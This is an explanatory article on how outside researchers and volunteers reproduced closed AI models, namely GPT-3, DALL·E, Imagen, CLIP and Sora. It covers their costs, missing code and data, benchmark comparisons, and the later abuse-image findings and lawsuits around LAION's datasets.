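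Meta let anyone download the smaller models, but gave out the largest only on request, for noncommercial research. It also released the training code. Meta AI called this the first release of a language model that size to include both the weights and the training code. *GPT-Free*, an article on the release, notes that a year earlier Google had published the code for its Switch Transformer but not the trained weights. Meta didn't publish its final dataset, although most of its components were public.

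Zhang and colleagues called the code "the final source of truth" for many details, including any they had forgotten to mention in the paper. The people reproducing GPT-3 did not have its code to consult. Researchers who wanted access to OPT-175B proposed uses ranging from mathematical proofs and protein design to translation for less common languages. Meta AI hoped the logbook would help newcomers to the field.

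### BLOOM, a publicly funded alternative

BigScience brought together more than a thousand researchers from many countries. The AI company Hugging Face did the most to start the project and develop its model, BLOOM, and French state research agencies contributed more than $3 million for computing. The consortium trained BLOOM for about three and a half months in 2022 on 384 A100 chips in Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

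Like Meta, BigScience argued that only a few companies could create or fully examine large language models, which shut out universities, nonprofits and smaller firms. It worked unusually openly, letting outsiders follow the training curves online during the run. The curves showed frequent spikes in the model's errors, which the team handled with an extra normalisation step and regular checkpoints.

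BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, but BigScience trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, so English made up a much smaller share of its training text than of GPT-3's. English benchmarks therefore measure only part of what BigScience was trying to achieve, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the training went badly. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model available for immediate download, including BLOOM, was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

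| | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Publication | February 2022 | May 2022 | July 2022 |
| Delay after GPT-3 | 20 months | 23 months | 25 months |
| Chips for the main run | 96 A100s | 992 A100s | 384 A100s |
| Main source of computing | CoreWeave | Meta | French state |
| Who could get the weights | Anyone | Approved researchers | Anyone who accepted limits on use |
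| Result against GPT-3 | Much smaller, so not a full match | Similar on most benchmarks, reportedly worse in use | Not clearly better; built for many languages |

Developers who kept their models private were much faster. DeepMind had Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper but didn't announce it for another year. Others had comparable models by May 2021. Cottier counted 13 GPT-3-like models by September 2022 and was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had made one alone. As with GPT-2, OpenAI's secrecy seems to have delayed the public more than it delayed competitors.

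### How much time the missing code cost

Cottier also estimated how much difference OpenAI's publication choices had made. For each estimate he gave a 90% confidence interval, a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

| OpenAI's choice | Effect on | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept training code private | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| Kept training code private | OPT-175B | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
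| Kept data and data-preparation code private | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |
| Published hyperparameters | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks saved | 0–6 weeks |
| Published hyperparameters | Any copy of GPT-3 | 8% of compute saved | 1–20% |

For EleutherAI, he looked at how long the volunteers had worked on their code. They started the project's public code repository in December 2020 and released the model 14 months later. He judged that a working example would have saved them a significant fraction of their programming time, but that they would still have had to adapt it to their own machines. Most of them were also working far less than full-time, which makes any delay longer in calendar months.

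For Meta, he started from the logbook, which covers about 11 weeks. He thought that a large technology company depended less on other people's code, and attributed the difference between the two projects to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. But his two guesses are nearly the same relative to the length of each project, since two months is about 14% of EleutherAI's 14 months and two weeks is about 18% of Meta's 11 weeks.

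He had even less information about the data. EleutherAI had reported that one stage of removing duplicates took several days, and he assumed the whole process took at least ten times as long.

The 8% figure is less precise than it looks, because it combines two opinions. Cottier first guessed that a developer spends 35% of a project's compute on finding good hyperparameters. A researcher who had trained large models at a company told him it was "maybe 10%". He gave that opinion three times the weight of his own, for an average of (3 × 10% + 35%) ÷ 4, or about 16%. He then halved the result, reasoning that a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from another model's. For OPT-175B, whose total computing cost he put at $6 million, he estimated a saving of about $440,000, with an interval from $68,000 to $1.6 million.

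An experiment comparing two similar teams, one with the code and one without, would settle these questions, but nobody has run one. Cottier described himself as highly uncertain and gave wide intervals. His estimates are best read as an informed person's judgement that not having the code delayed teams by weeks or months, not years.

Some details of the projects suggest that he may have overestimated the value of OpenAI's code. Nvidia had already published Megatron-LM, a program for training very large language models, and both EleutherAI and Meta built on it. It included an example script for a model of GPT-3's size, and Meta took the starting values of its weights from that script. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, while the reproducers used A100s, and Meta's engineers were surprised by how much the best settings differed between the two. However, Meta lost its early experiments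 to a bug and spent a month on false starts. Code that had already produced a good model might have spared it much of that trouble.

Cottier thought computing power was a bigger obstacle than any missing information. He also doubted that code published long after a model would help the leading developers, who had their own code. He was 90% confident that it would speed up their next releases by no more than a month.

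### Copying GPT-3's weaknesses

The reproducers could use GPT-3's published settings instead of searching for their own, but those settings also led them towards an inefficient design. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text used to train them. The compute for a training run, in FLOPs, is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that is about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs.

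DeepMind's formula predicts how well a model of a given size will do after training on a given amount of text. Cottier used it to find the least computation needed to train a model that should predict text as well as GPT-3. The model would have only 15 billion parameters and be trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOPs, a third as many as GPT-3 took.

By this calculation, GPT-NeoX-20B was already large enough to match GPT-3, but it had trained on only about 470 billion tokens, less than half the text in Cottier's example. EleutherAI would have needed a larger dataset than the Pile, and even then, predicting text as well as GPT-3 wouldn't guarantee equal scores on particular tasks. Still, a shortage of text and computing may have held the volunteers back more than their inability to build a model of GPT-3's size.

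Meta had finished training OPT-175B two months before DeepMind published its result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that their models might improve with more data. When later asked what she would change if she could start again, Zhang said she would use much more data, which she thought mattered far more than hyperparameters.

### What became of the models and their makers

OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on its API in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat the old comparisons or run new tests on them. Anyone could copy the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and the smaller OPT models from public sites. These models remain useful for research on how language models behave, even though much smaller modern models outperform them.

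EleutherAI became a nonprofit in 2023 and shifted from trying to reproduce GPT-3 to building models for research, including the Pythia family. Its openness about data also exposed it to legal trouble. One part of the Pile was nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library, and the site that hosted them took them down in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement, the Common Pile, made from public-domain and openly licensed text. OpenAI never published its own book collections, so outsiders couldn't check them the same way.

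Meta followed OPT with Llama in 2023. The Llama models were far more popular, but Meta released them without the training code, the training data or anything like the OPT logbook. BigScience wound down after BLOOM, and some of its members went on to BigCode, a similar project for models that write computer code. OpenAI didn't release the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

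## DALL·E and Imagen, image generators reproduced from their papers

OpenAI announced DALL·E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021, and its successor, DALL·E 2, in April 2022. Google followed with Imagen that May. Both companies published long technical papers but kept the trained generators private. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) credits DALL·E with starting this trend among image generators.

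Some outsiders wrote code from the papers but had no trained model, while others trained much smaller versions of the models. The volunteers who got furthest rebuilt the missing training data. Their work led to good open models, and later to lawsuits and the discovery of child abuse images in the data.

### What OpenAI published

Alongside DALL·E, OpenAI announced CLIP, which measures how well a caption fits an image. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the networks on batches of 32,768 images with their captions. Each training step made the embeddings of true pairs more alike and those of mismatched pairs less alike. The paper gives the core of this method in under a dozen lines of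 simplified code.

OpenAI released CLIP's weights and the code to run it, but not the full training code or the 400 million image-caption pairs. Radford and colleagues say they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term. They describe where they searched only as a variety of public sources on the internet.

DALL·E uses a network called a discrete VAE to compress a picture into a 32-by-32 grid of tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possibilities. A transformer then learns to predict these tokens one by one from the caption, much as GPT-3, also a transformer, predicts text. The discrete VAE turns the predicted tokens back into a picture. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) generated 512 candidates per caption for most of their results and used CLIP to pick the best.

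OpenAI released only the discrete VAE from DALL·E. Anyone could use it to compress and reconstruct images, but it couldn't generate new ones from text without the transformer.

The paper gave many details of the transformer, including its layout, batch size and optimiser settings. It even included the code that cropped the training images. The team gave pages of advice on what they found hardest, training in low-precision arithmetic without rounding small numbers to zero. Other decisions were harder to copy. The team halved the learning rate five times, whenever the model seemed to stop improving. They described some of their data filters in words and named three public sources, but didn't say where the rest of the 250 million pairs came from.

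DALL·E 2 uses diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's several networks. The prior uses the caption to predict the CLIP embedding of a suitable image. The decoder generates a small picture from that embedding, and two more networks enlarge it to 1,024 pixels on each side.

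The DALL·E 2 paper includes a table of hyperparameters for the system's networks, but the system relied on a larger CLIP model than any OpenAI had released. OpenAI's production version also differed from the one in the paper, so even a perfect reproduction of the paper would not have matched the product. OpenAI had modified the design and trained the model for longer, on a larger dataset filtered for safety and visual appeal. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists DALL·E 2 as closed source and available through an API.

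### Why Google withheld Imagen

Imagen also uses diffusion, but it encodes text with T5-XXL, a language model that Google had already released. One diffusion network generates a 64-by-64-pixel image, and two others enlarge it. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that a larger language model improved the images more than a larger diffusion network did. This helped anyone reproducing Imagen, because they could download the language model.

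The table compares the three generators. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs. Lower is better, but the score doesn't always match people's judgement.

| | DALL·E | DALL·E 2 | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the main network | 12 billion | 3.5 billion | 2 billion |
| Image-caption pairs for the generator | 250 million | 250 million | 860 million |
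| FID on COCO, a set of captioned photos | 17.89 | 10.39 | 7.27 |
| Released besides the paper | Discrete VAE | Access through OpenAI's servers | 200 test prompts |

Google didn't release Imagen's code or weights, or offer a demo. Saharia and colleagues worried that people would use such models for harassment and misinformation. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. When raters were shown an Imagen picture and a real photograph and had to choose the more realistic one, they chose Imagen's 39.5% of the time overall and 43.9% of the time for images without people.

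The training data was another reason to withhold Imagen. Nearly half of its image-text pairs came from LAION-400M, a public dataset built by volunteers, in which outside researchers had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google Research's *Imagen*, a web page that accompanied the paper, cites the risk that the model had learned these stereotypes as a reason not to release it without further safeguards. The other 460 million pairs came from Google's internal datasets, which outsiders couldn't audit.

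These concerns apply more to the weights or a demo than to the training code, which can't generate images by itself. Saharia and colleagues didn't discuss the code separately or mention competition. They planned to look for a way to allow outside audits without unrestricted access. Google later sold access to newer versions of Imagen through its cloud service but didn't publish their weights.

### Code without a trained model

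Phil Wang, a programmer known online as lucidrains, writes his own versions of models described in research papers. PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists 317 packages under his name, including ones for DALL·E, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Parti (another Google image generator). He began the DALL·E 2 and Imagen packages within days of the papers' publication.

These packages are reimplementations without trained weights. According to the SourceForge description of Wang's DALLE2-pytorch, users had to train a CLIP model, then the decoder, then the prior. They also had to find their own images and computers. The hyperparameters in OpenAI's paper could help them choose settings, but couldn't replace hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

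People mostly used Wang's earlier DALL·E code for small experiments. Ecosyste.ms' *DALL-E in Pytorch*, a copy of the project's notes on an index of open-source software, mentions a volunteer who trained a six-layer model on 2,000 landscape pictures and an engineer at the Korean company Naver who trained one on a dataset of birds. These runs showed that the code worked, but they were too small to show whether it would match OpenAI's results. OpenAI's model had 64 layers and was trained on 250 million image-text pairs.

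The DALL·E 2 version drew much more interest. By October 2024, over 11,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it, according to Ecosyste.ms. Volunteers at LAION, the nonprofit behind LAION-400M, used the code to train parts of DALL·E 2 and published the resulting weights. In acknowledgements also copied on Ecosyste.ms, they thanked the company Stability AI for computing power, "without that these models would not exist". On Replicate's *conditioned prior* page, they noted that their prior recreates one part of the paper and isn't the DALL·E 2 that people had seen online.

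A fuller reproduction of Imagen came in April 2023, when DeepFloyd, a research group at Stability AI, released the weights of IF, a model with the same basic design and the same T5-XXL language model. DeepFloyd reported an FID of 6.66 on COCO, slightly better than Imagen's 7.27. The group had a company's computers and about a billion image-caption pairs selected from LAION's data, resources that users of Wang's code usually lacked.

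### DALL·E mini, a much smaller copy

In July 2021 Boris Dayma, a machine-learning consultant, and several colleagues built a small version of DALL·E during a community event run by Hugging Face and Google Cloud. *DALL-E Mini Explained*, the team's account published by Weights & Biases, lists the model's size as about 0.4 billion parameters, 27 times smaller than DALL·E. They trained it on about 15 million image-caption pairs for three days, using a single TPU v3-8, a Google machine with eight processor cores.

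They saved most of the work by starting from other people's models. They adjusted an existing image-compression network for about 20 hours and started from BART, a language model from Facebook, to read the captions. They used OpenAI's CLIP to pick the best eight of 128 generated pictures. They also represented each picture with 256 tokens instead of 1,024, which sped up both training and generation.

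Google provided the machines to train DALL·E mini for free. At $2.40 an hour for the TPU, the final run would have cost less than $200, and experiments would have added about $1,000. The team couldn't reuse DALL·E's learning rate because the two models were too different, so they spent half a day searching for one and then tested several in longer runs. They settled on 0.005, about 11 times the highest rate in OpenAI's paper.

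The results were much worse than DALL·E's. The model drew distorted faces and unrealistic animals, and small changes in a prompt's wording affected the images a lot. It could draw a logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado but failed with "a logo of a computer". The team judged quality by looking at samples and didn't publish a score that could be compared with OpenAI's. The model was still improving when the team's access to the TPU ended.

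After upgrades, DALL·E mini became a craze in June 2022 and was renamed Craiyon. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people were making around 50,000 pictures a day with it. It presents these mostly cheerful pictures as a counterpoint to OpenAI's fears of misuse. But DALL·E mini couldn't draw a convincing face, so its output was weak evidence about whether people would use a better model to make fake photographs.

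Researchers also used copies in place of DALL·E. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a study of how well models handle detailed descriptions of food, tested two smaller public versions because DALL·E's weights weren't available. One of them, minDALL-E from the Korean company Kakao Brain, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 14 million image-text pairs. Results from such models reveal little about OpenAI's original.

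### How LAION rebuilt the data

LAION is a German nonprofit that began as a group of volunteers in 2021. OpenAI had released CLIP's weights but withheld its training data, so LAION made a substitute for the data. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with the short text descriptions that websites provide for blind users and search engines. It then used one of the released CLIP models to compare each image with its description, and discarded pairs that didn't match well.

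LAION-400M came out in August 2021 with as many image-text pairs as CLIP's dataset. LAION-5B followed in March 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion had English text. LAION published the descriptions and links to the images, not the images themselves. People who download the images later get fewer of them, because some disappear from the web. *Stretching Each Dollar*, a 2025 paper on cheap training, reports that only about 60% of the links worked in the part of a similar dataset it tried to download.

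The best-known model trained on LAION's data is Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022 by Stability AI and researchers from LMU Munich and the company Runway. It runs the diffusion process on a compressed version of the picture, which takes far less computing than working on the pixels. It gave people open weights for a generator broadly similar in ability to DALL·E 2 and Imagen, though it wasn't a copy of either. The first version used OpenAI's CLIP to encode prompts. Version 2 used OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION's data (Wortsman, 2023, *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*).

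### How closely OpenCLIP matched CLIP

The OpenCLIP team first checked their code separately from the data by training a model on a public set of 15 million images that OpenAI had also used for a small CLIP model. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, their model scored 32.7% and OpenAI's scored 31.3%, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms. Neither model was trained on ImageNet, and both chose from the category names. The similar scores are good evidence that the new training code was sound.

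The team then trained a larger network, ViT-B/32, on LAION-400M. It scored 62.9%, against 63.2% for OpenAI's model with the same design. That run took about 36 hours on 128 A100 chips, according to OpenCLIP documentation on Mintlify. For the largest models, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used up to 1,520 A100s, mainly at a German public supercomputing centre. They trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B:

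| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on 35 datasets | Finding the right COCO image in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 54.6% | 71.1% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 (larger) | 78.0% | 56.4% | 73.4% |

The two ViT-L/14 models have the same design and nearly the same ImageNet score, but OpenCLIP's is ten points better at finding the image that matches a caption. It also needed more training to match OpenAI's on ImageNet. OpenCLIP's model was trained on 32 billion examples, counting repeats, and OpenAI's on 13 billion, according to a later table in the project notes on Ecosyste.ms.

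Cherti and colleagues fitted curves of the form E = βC^α, where E is the error rate, C is the training compute, and α shows how fast the error falls as compute grows. On ImageNet, α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for OpenCLIP's, which means that ten times the compute would cut OpenAI's error by about 31% and OpenCLIP's by about 22%. When the task was to find COCO images from captions, the same increase would cut OpenCLIP's error more, by about 17%, compared with about 11% for OpenAI's.

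The OpenCLIP researchers ruled out batch size as an explanation because, although they had used larger batches than OpenAI, tests with different sizes changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5%. They suspected the data, since they had closely followed OpenAI's network designs and training methods. OpenAI's search terms had included every entry in WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its categories, which may have made the CLIP data especially suitable for the ImageNet test. LAION had selected pairs by how well the picture matched the text, which is close to what the COCO test measures.

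This remained a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI could train a model on the original data. Cherti and colleagues also had only three OpenAI networks to fit curves to, and they couldn't add more without the dataset. They suggested rebuilding the LAION data with different filters to see whether the pattern changed, but didn't try this in that study.

Later work made the suspicion more plausible. In 2023 researchers at Meta followed OpenAI's description of its search terms and collected 400 million pairs from Common Crawl. Their ViT-B/16 scored 70.8% on ImageNet, against 68.3% for OpenAI's. Another public dataset, DataComp-1B, raised ViT-L/14's score to 79.2% with the same number of training examples as OpenAI's model, 13 billion. Well-chosen open data could therefore beat CLIP's, though neither result shows what was in OpenAI's dataset.

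### Abuse images and lawsuits

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. He used the dataset's own safety labels to find likely cases, then compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so that nobody at Stanford had to view them. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. He warned that the true number was probably higher, because the databases contain only images investigators already know about.

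LAION took its datasets offline. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection groups, including the Internet Watch Foundation, had helped it remove 2,236 links, many of which no longer worked. Researchers could use nearly the same data again, but the new release couldn't change models already trained on the old version. Thiel had recommended that sites stop distributing, where feasible, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures.

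He could do this research because LAION had published its links. Outsiders couldn't run the same check on the private data behind DALL·E 2, or on Google's 460 million internal pairs, so the findings don't show that open datasets contain more abuse material than closed ones. But LAION had also given anyone who wanted such material a list of links to it, and Stable Diffusion's users could remove its safety filter, which users of a model on OpenAI's servers couldn't do.

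Open data also made it easier for copyright holders to find out that developers had used their work. In January 2023 three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in California. The same month, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London. In August 2024 the judge in California allowed the artists' main copyright claims to proceed. During the London trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, ruling that the model's weights didn't store copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over imitations of its watermark in some generated pictures.

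Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION. LAION published links to images rather than the images themselves, but it had downloaded his picture to check whether it matched its description. In September 2024 a court in Hamburg ruled that a legal exception for scientific research covered this copying, and a higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. That exception wouldn't necessarily protect a company training a commercial model.

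### What training from scratch costs now

Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, put the cost at $600,000. *Stretching Each Dollar* assumes a price of $1.50 an hour for an A100, at which the cost would be $225,000. Cheaper versions followed, including one by Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped reproduce GPT-2 as a student at Brown, and his colleagues. They got the cost of a model like Stable Diffusion 2 below $50,000, and used pictures with Creative Commons licences to reduce the copyright problem.

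Sehwag and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Stretching Each Dollar*, training a model with 1.16 billion parameters for $1,890, or about 63 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. They divided each picture into small patches and hid 75% of them for most of the training, so the main network had far less to process. A small network processed all the patches first, which preserved some information about the hidden ones. They did most of the training on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels before moving to 512 by 512, and finished each phase with no patches hidden.

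The model's FID on COCO was 12.7, better than the original DALL·E's 17.89 but worse than the scores of DALL·E 2 and Imagen. These scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the teams used different evaluation software and settings. The $1,890 cost also excludes failed experiments and some data preparation. It was low partly because others had already paid for expensive training. About 40% of the 37 million training pictures came from other image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the team used existing models to compress the pictures and read the text.

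Developers who want a model close to the best still spend far more. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that Alibaba's model took 314,000 hours on H800 chips, about $628,000 at $2 an hour, and was trained without other models' outputs. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a five-billion-parameter model that took 125,000 hours on the slower A800, which its developers estimate is 10–20% of the compute used for Z-Image. The model learned the general content of a picture before the fine detail, with help from an existing image-recognition network.

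| Model | Parameters | Computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | 0.9 billion | 150,000 A100-hours | $225,000–600,000 |
| *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025) | 1.16 billion | 500 H100-hours | $1,890 |
| *Z-Image* (2025) | 6 billion | 314,000 H800-hours | $628,000 |
| *SeFi-Image* (2026) | 5 billion | 125,000 A800-hours | $190,000, at $1.50 an hour |
| *Asuka-FM* (2026) | 0.2 billion | 160 RTX 4090-hours | under $55 |

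The cheapest run in the table used a single gaming graphics card. In *Asuka-FM*, González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) trained their small model from scratch in about a week, first at 256 and then at 512 pixels. They, too, used an existing network to compress the pictures, and running it took up much of each training step. The pictures they show are hand-picked, so they better reflect the model's best output than its usual output.

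## Sora, a video generator announced without its method

OpenAI announced Sora on February 15, 2024. The model turned written descriptions into videos up to a minute long, while most earlier tools stopped after a few seconds. OpenAI published a web page with sample videos and an outline of the design, but left out settings such as layer counts and learning rates. It had included these in its papers on GPT-3 and DALL·E, so people trying to reproduce those models could work from them.

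### What OpenAI described and what it left out

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), a technical report published as a web page, states near the top: "Model and implementation details are not included in this report." It gives no reason for leaving them out. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, later announced its drug-design system IsoDDE in much the same way.

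OpenAI did outline the method. A compression network shrinks each video in space and time. The compressed video then becomes a sequence of small blocks called spacetime patches, which serve the same purpose as tokens in a language model. A transformer generates the patches by diffusion, the method behind DALL·E 2 and Imagen, so researchers call the design a diffusion transformer. The size of the starting grid of random patches determines the size of the video, and a decoder turns the finished patches into pixels.

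OpenAI also reported that training on videos in their original shapes, rather than cropping them to squares, made Sora better at keeping the subject in the frame. The company used a separate model to write detailed captions for all the training videos, and a GPT model to expand users' short prompts into the same style.

The report doesn't give Sora's size, its hyperparameters, the amount or source of its training video, or the computing power used. It has no benchmark scores, only examples of what Sora did well and what it did badly, such as shattering glass. OpenAI didn't open Sora to the public until December 2024, so for ten months most outsiders could judge it only by videos OpenAI chose to show.

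### Inferring a design

Before the end of February, researchers at Lehigh University and Microsoft Research published *Sora* (2024), a review in which they tried to reverse-engineer the model. They complained that OpenAI had described it only in outline, which made it difficult to reproduce. Much of their evidence came from the 32 references in OpenAI's report. These included the public paper that introduced the diffusion transformer, co-written by William Peebles, one of Sora's developers. The basic design was therefore well documented, and outsiders mostly had to guess how OpenAI had adapted it to video.

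The reviewers thought OpenAI had probably trained its own compression network on images and videos together. To handle videos of different sizes, they expected it to pack patches into very long sequences, even though this takes a lot of computation. They also speculated that Sora used a chain of networks, with one making a small video and others enlarging it. They based this guess on older systems such as Google's Imagen Video, which used seven models in a row. OpenAI's report doesn't mention such a chain.

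One of the reviewers' guesses contradicted OpenAI's statement in the report that Sora learned to predict the original, clean patches. The reviewers thought it more likely that Sora predicted a combination of the clean video and the noise, a method known as v-prediction, because this had worked better in other models. OpenAI may have been simplifying, but nobody outside the company could check.

### Open-Sora and the Open-Sora Plan

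Two similarly named projects, Open-Sora from the company HPC-AI Tech and the Open-Sora Plan from a group at Peking University, released their first versions in March 2024. According to *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024), a survey of such models, both began with the source code of Latte, an earlier video diffusion transformer. This public code gave them a working base that OpenAI hadn't provided.

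*Open-Sora* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's first three versions. The third, Open-Sora 1.2, had 1.1 billion parameters and took about 35,000 hours on H100 chips to train. The team started from PixArt, an open image generator, and added layers that connect each frame to the others. They trained on 30 million clips, about 80,000 hours of video, all from public sources so that others could repeat the work.

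The team's versions 1.0 and 1.1 used a compression network designed for still images and kept only one frame in three, which made the motion less fluid. For version 1.2, the team built a network that also compressed video across time, as OpenAI had described, which allowed it to keep every frame.

Zheng and colleagues say they reproduced nearly all the techniques in OpenAI's report, but their videos lasted at most 16 seconds, while Sora's could last a minute. The report named techniques without saying how much data or computing each one needed, so a team could implement them all and still get a much weaker model.

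The Peking University group set out to re-implement a model like Sora and published its code and weights. In *Open-Sora Plan* (2024), the group describes training its own image generator and then teaching it to make videos, using 256 chips for the last stage. The group also built its own compression network.

The Open-Sora Plan's most distinctive choice concerned attention, the part of a transformer that lets patches exchange information. Connecting every patch to every other works well, but the computation required grows with the square of their number. Both projects at first reduced this by connecting patches within a frame and across time in separate steps. The Open-Sora Plan then tried full attention, and later a pattern that needs less computation, in which most layers connect each patch to about a quarter of the others. The group calculated that information takes 1.56 steps on average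 to get from one patch to another with this pattern, compared with 1 for full attention and 1.96 for the original method.

The table shows how differently the three groups filled the same gaps.

| Question | Lehigh and Microsoft's guess about Sora | Open-Sora 1.2 | Open-Sora Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to compress video | New network for space and time | Image network plus a new one for time | New network for space and time |
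| How to handle different sizes | Pack patches into long sequences | Group videos of the same size | Group videos, with limits on the number of tokens |
| What the model predicts | Mix of clean video and noise (v-prediction) | Difference between clean video and noise | Mix of clean video and noise (v-prediction) |

Open-Sora uses a method called flow matching. During training, the program mixes a clean video X₀ with random noise X₁ to get Xₜ = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁, where t runs from 0 (all video) to 1 (all noise). The network is given this mixture and learns to predict X₀ − X₁, the direction from the noise back to the video.

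### Open-Sora 2.0 for about $200,000

HPC-AI Tech released a larger model in March 2025. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-Sora 2.0* that it had 11 billion parameters, ten times as many as version 1.2, and made videos about five seconds long. They trained it in three stages on progressively smaller and better sets of clips. Automatic filters removed clips that were blurry, shaky or unattractive, had too much or too little motion, or contained too much text.

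| Stage | Clips | H200 chips | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 224 | 10 | $107,500 |
| Text and image to video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 192 | 2 | $18,400 |
| Text and image to video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 192 | 8 | $73,700 |

The total is 4,160 chip-days, or $199,680 at $2 per chip-hour. The team spent most of it on low-resolution videos because training on a five-second clip was about 40 times slower at 768 pixels than at 256. The model learned how things move from the low-resolution clips and needed only a short period of training on sharper ones.

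It also started from Flux, an open image generator with 11 billion parameters, so it could already generate images before training on any video. Peng and colleagues don't estimate how much this saved. As a rough comparison, Alibaba's image generator Z-Image, which has about half as many parameters, cost around $628,000 at the same hourly price. Training an image model of Flux's size could easily have cost more than the entire video run.

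The team reused other expensive parts. They took the compression network from Tencent's open video model HunyuanVideo, used Google's T5-XXL and OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts, and used existing models to write the captions. The $200,000 covers one complete training run, so it excludes failed experiments, salaries, and the cost of making these other models.

Peng and colleagues estimate that comparable models, including Meta's Movie Gen, cost five to ten times as much to train. They couldn't include Sora in the comparison because OpenAI hadn't disclosed its training compute.

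They also tested how far they could compress video, since OpenAI's report didn't say how much Sora did. A new network reduced each side of the picture 32-fold instead of eightfold. This cut a five-second video from 76,000 tokens to 19,000 and made generation over ten times faster, but the results were blurrier. The team didn't have enough computing power to finish training that version, and released it for others to explore.

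HPC-AI Tech called Open-Sora 2.0 fully open-source. Its paper explains how the team filtered the videos but doesn't name their source, whereas the paper on version 1.2 had listed its public datasets. Anyone repeating the work on version 2.0 would have to find 70 million clips of their own.

### What the scores against Sora show

The main comparison with Sora uses VBench (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024), an automatic benchmark for short videos. VBench divides video quality into dimensions, such as how smooth the motion is, how attractive the images are and whether the subject keeps the same appearance. Each dimension has its own prompts and method of measurement, and Huang, He and colleagues checked the results against people's preferences.

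Peng and colleagues report that Open-Sora's gap to Sora shrank from 4.52% to 0.69% between versions 1.2 and 2.0. Version 1.2 scored 79.76 out of 100, so these gaps would put Sora at about 84.3 and version 2.0 at about 83.6. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues list the Open-Sora Plan's version 1.3 at 77.23.

Part of the improvement comes from Flux. By default, Open-Sora 2.0 uses Flux to generate the first frame and then animates it, and Peng and colleagues credit this two-step process for their lead over other open models on VBench. The total VBench score also favours good-looking videos, since visual quality counts four times as much as matching the prompt in the figures that Zheng and colleagues give.

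VBench also doesn't test much of what made Sora impressive. *VBench-2.0* (2025), its follow-up, says the original measures "superficial faithfulness", meaning how convincing a video looks. A model could do well on short clips but fail to keep a character consistent for a minute or make objects obey physics. Open-Sora 2.0 couldn't generate a one-minute video in a single pass.

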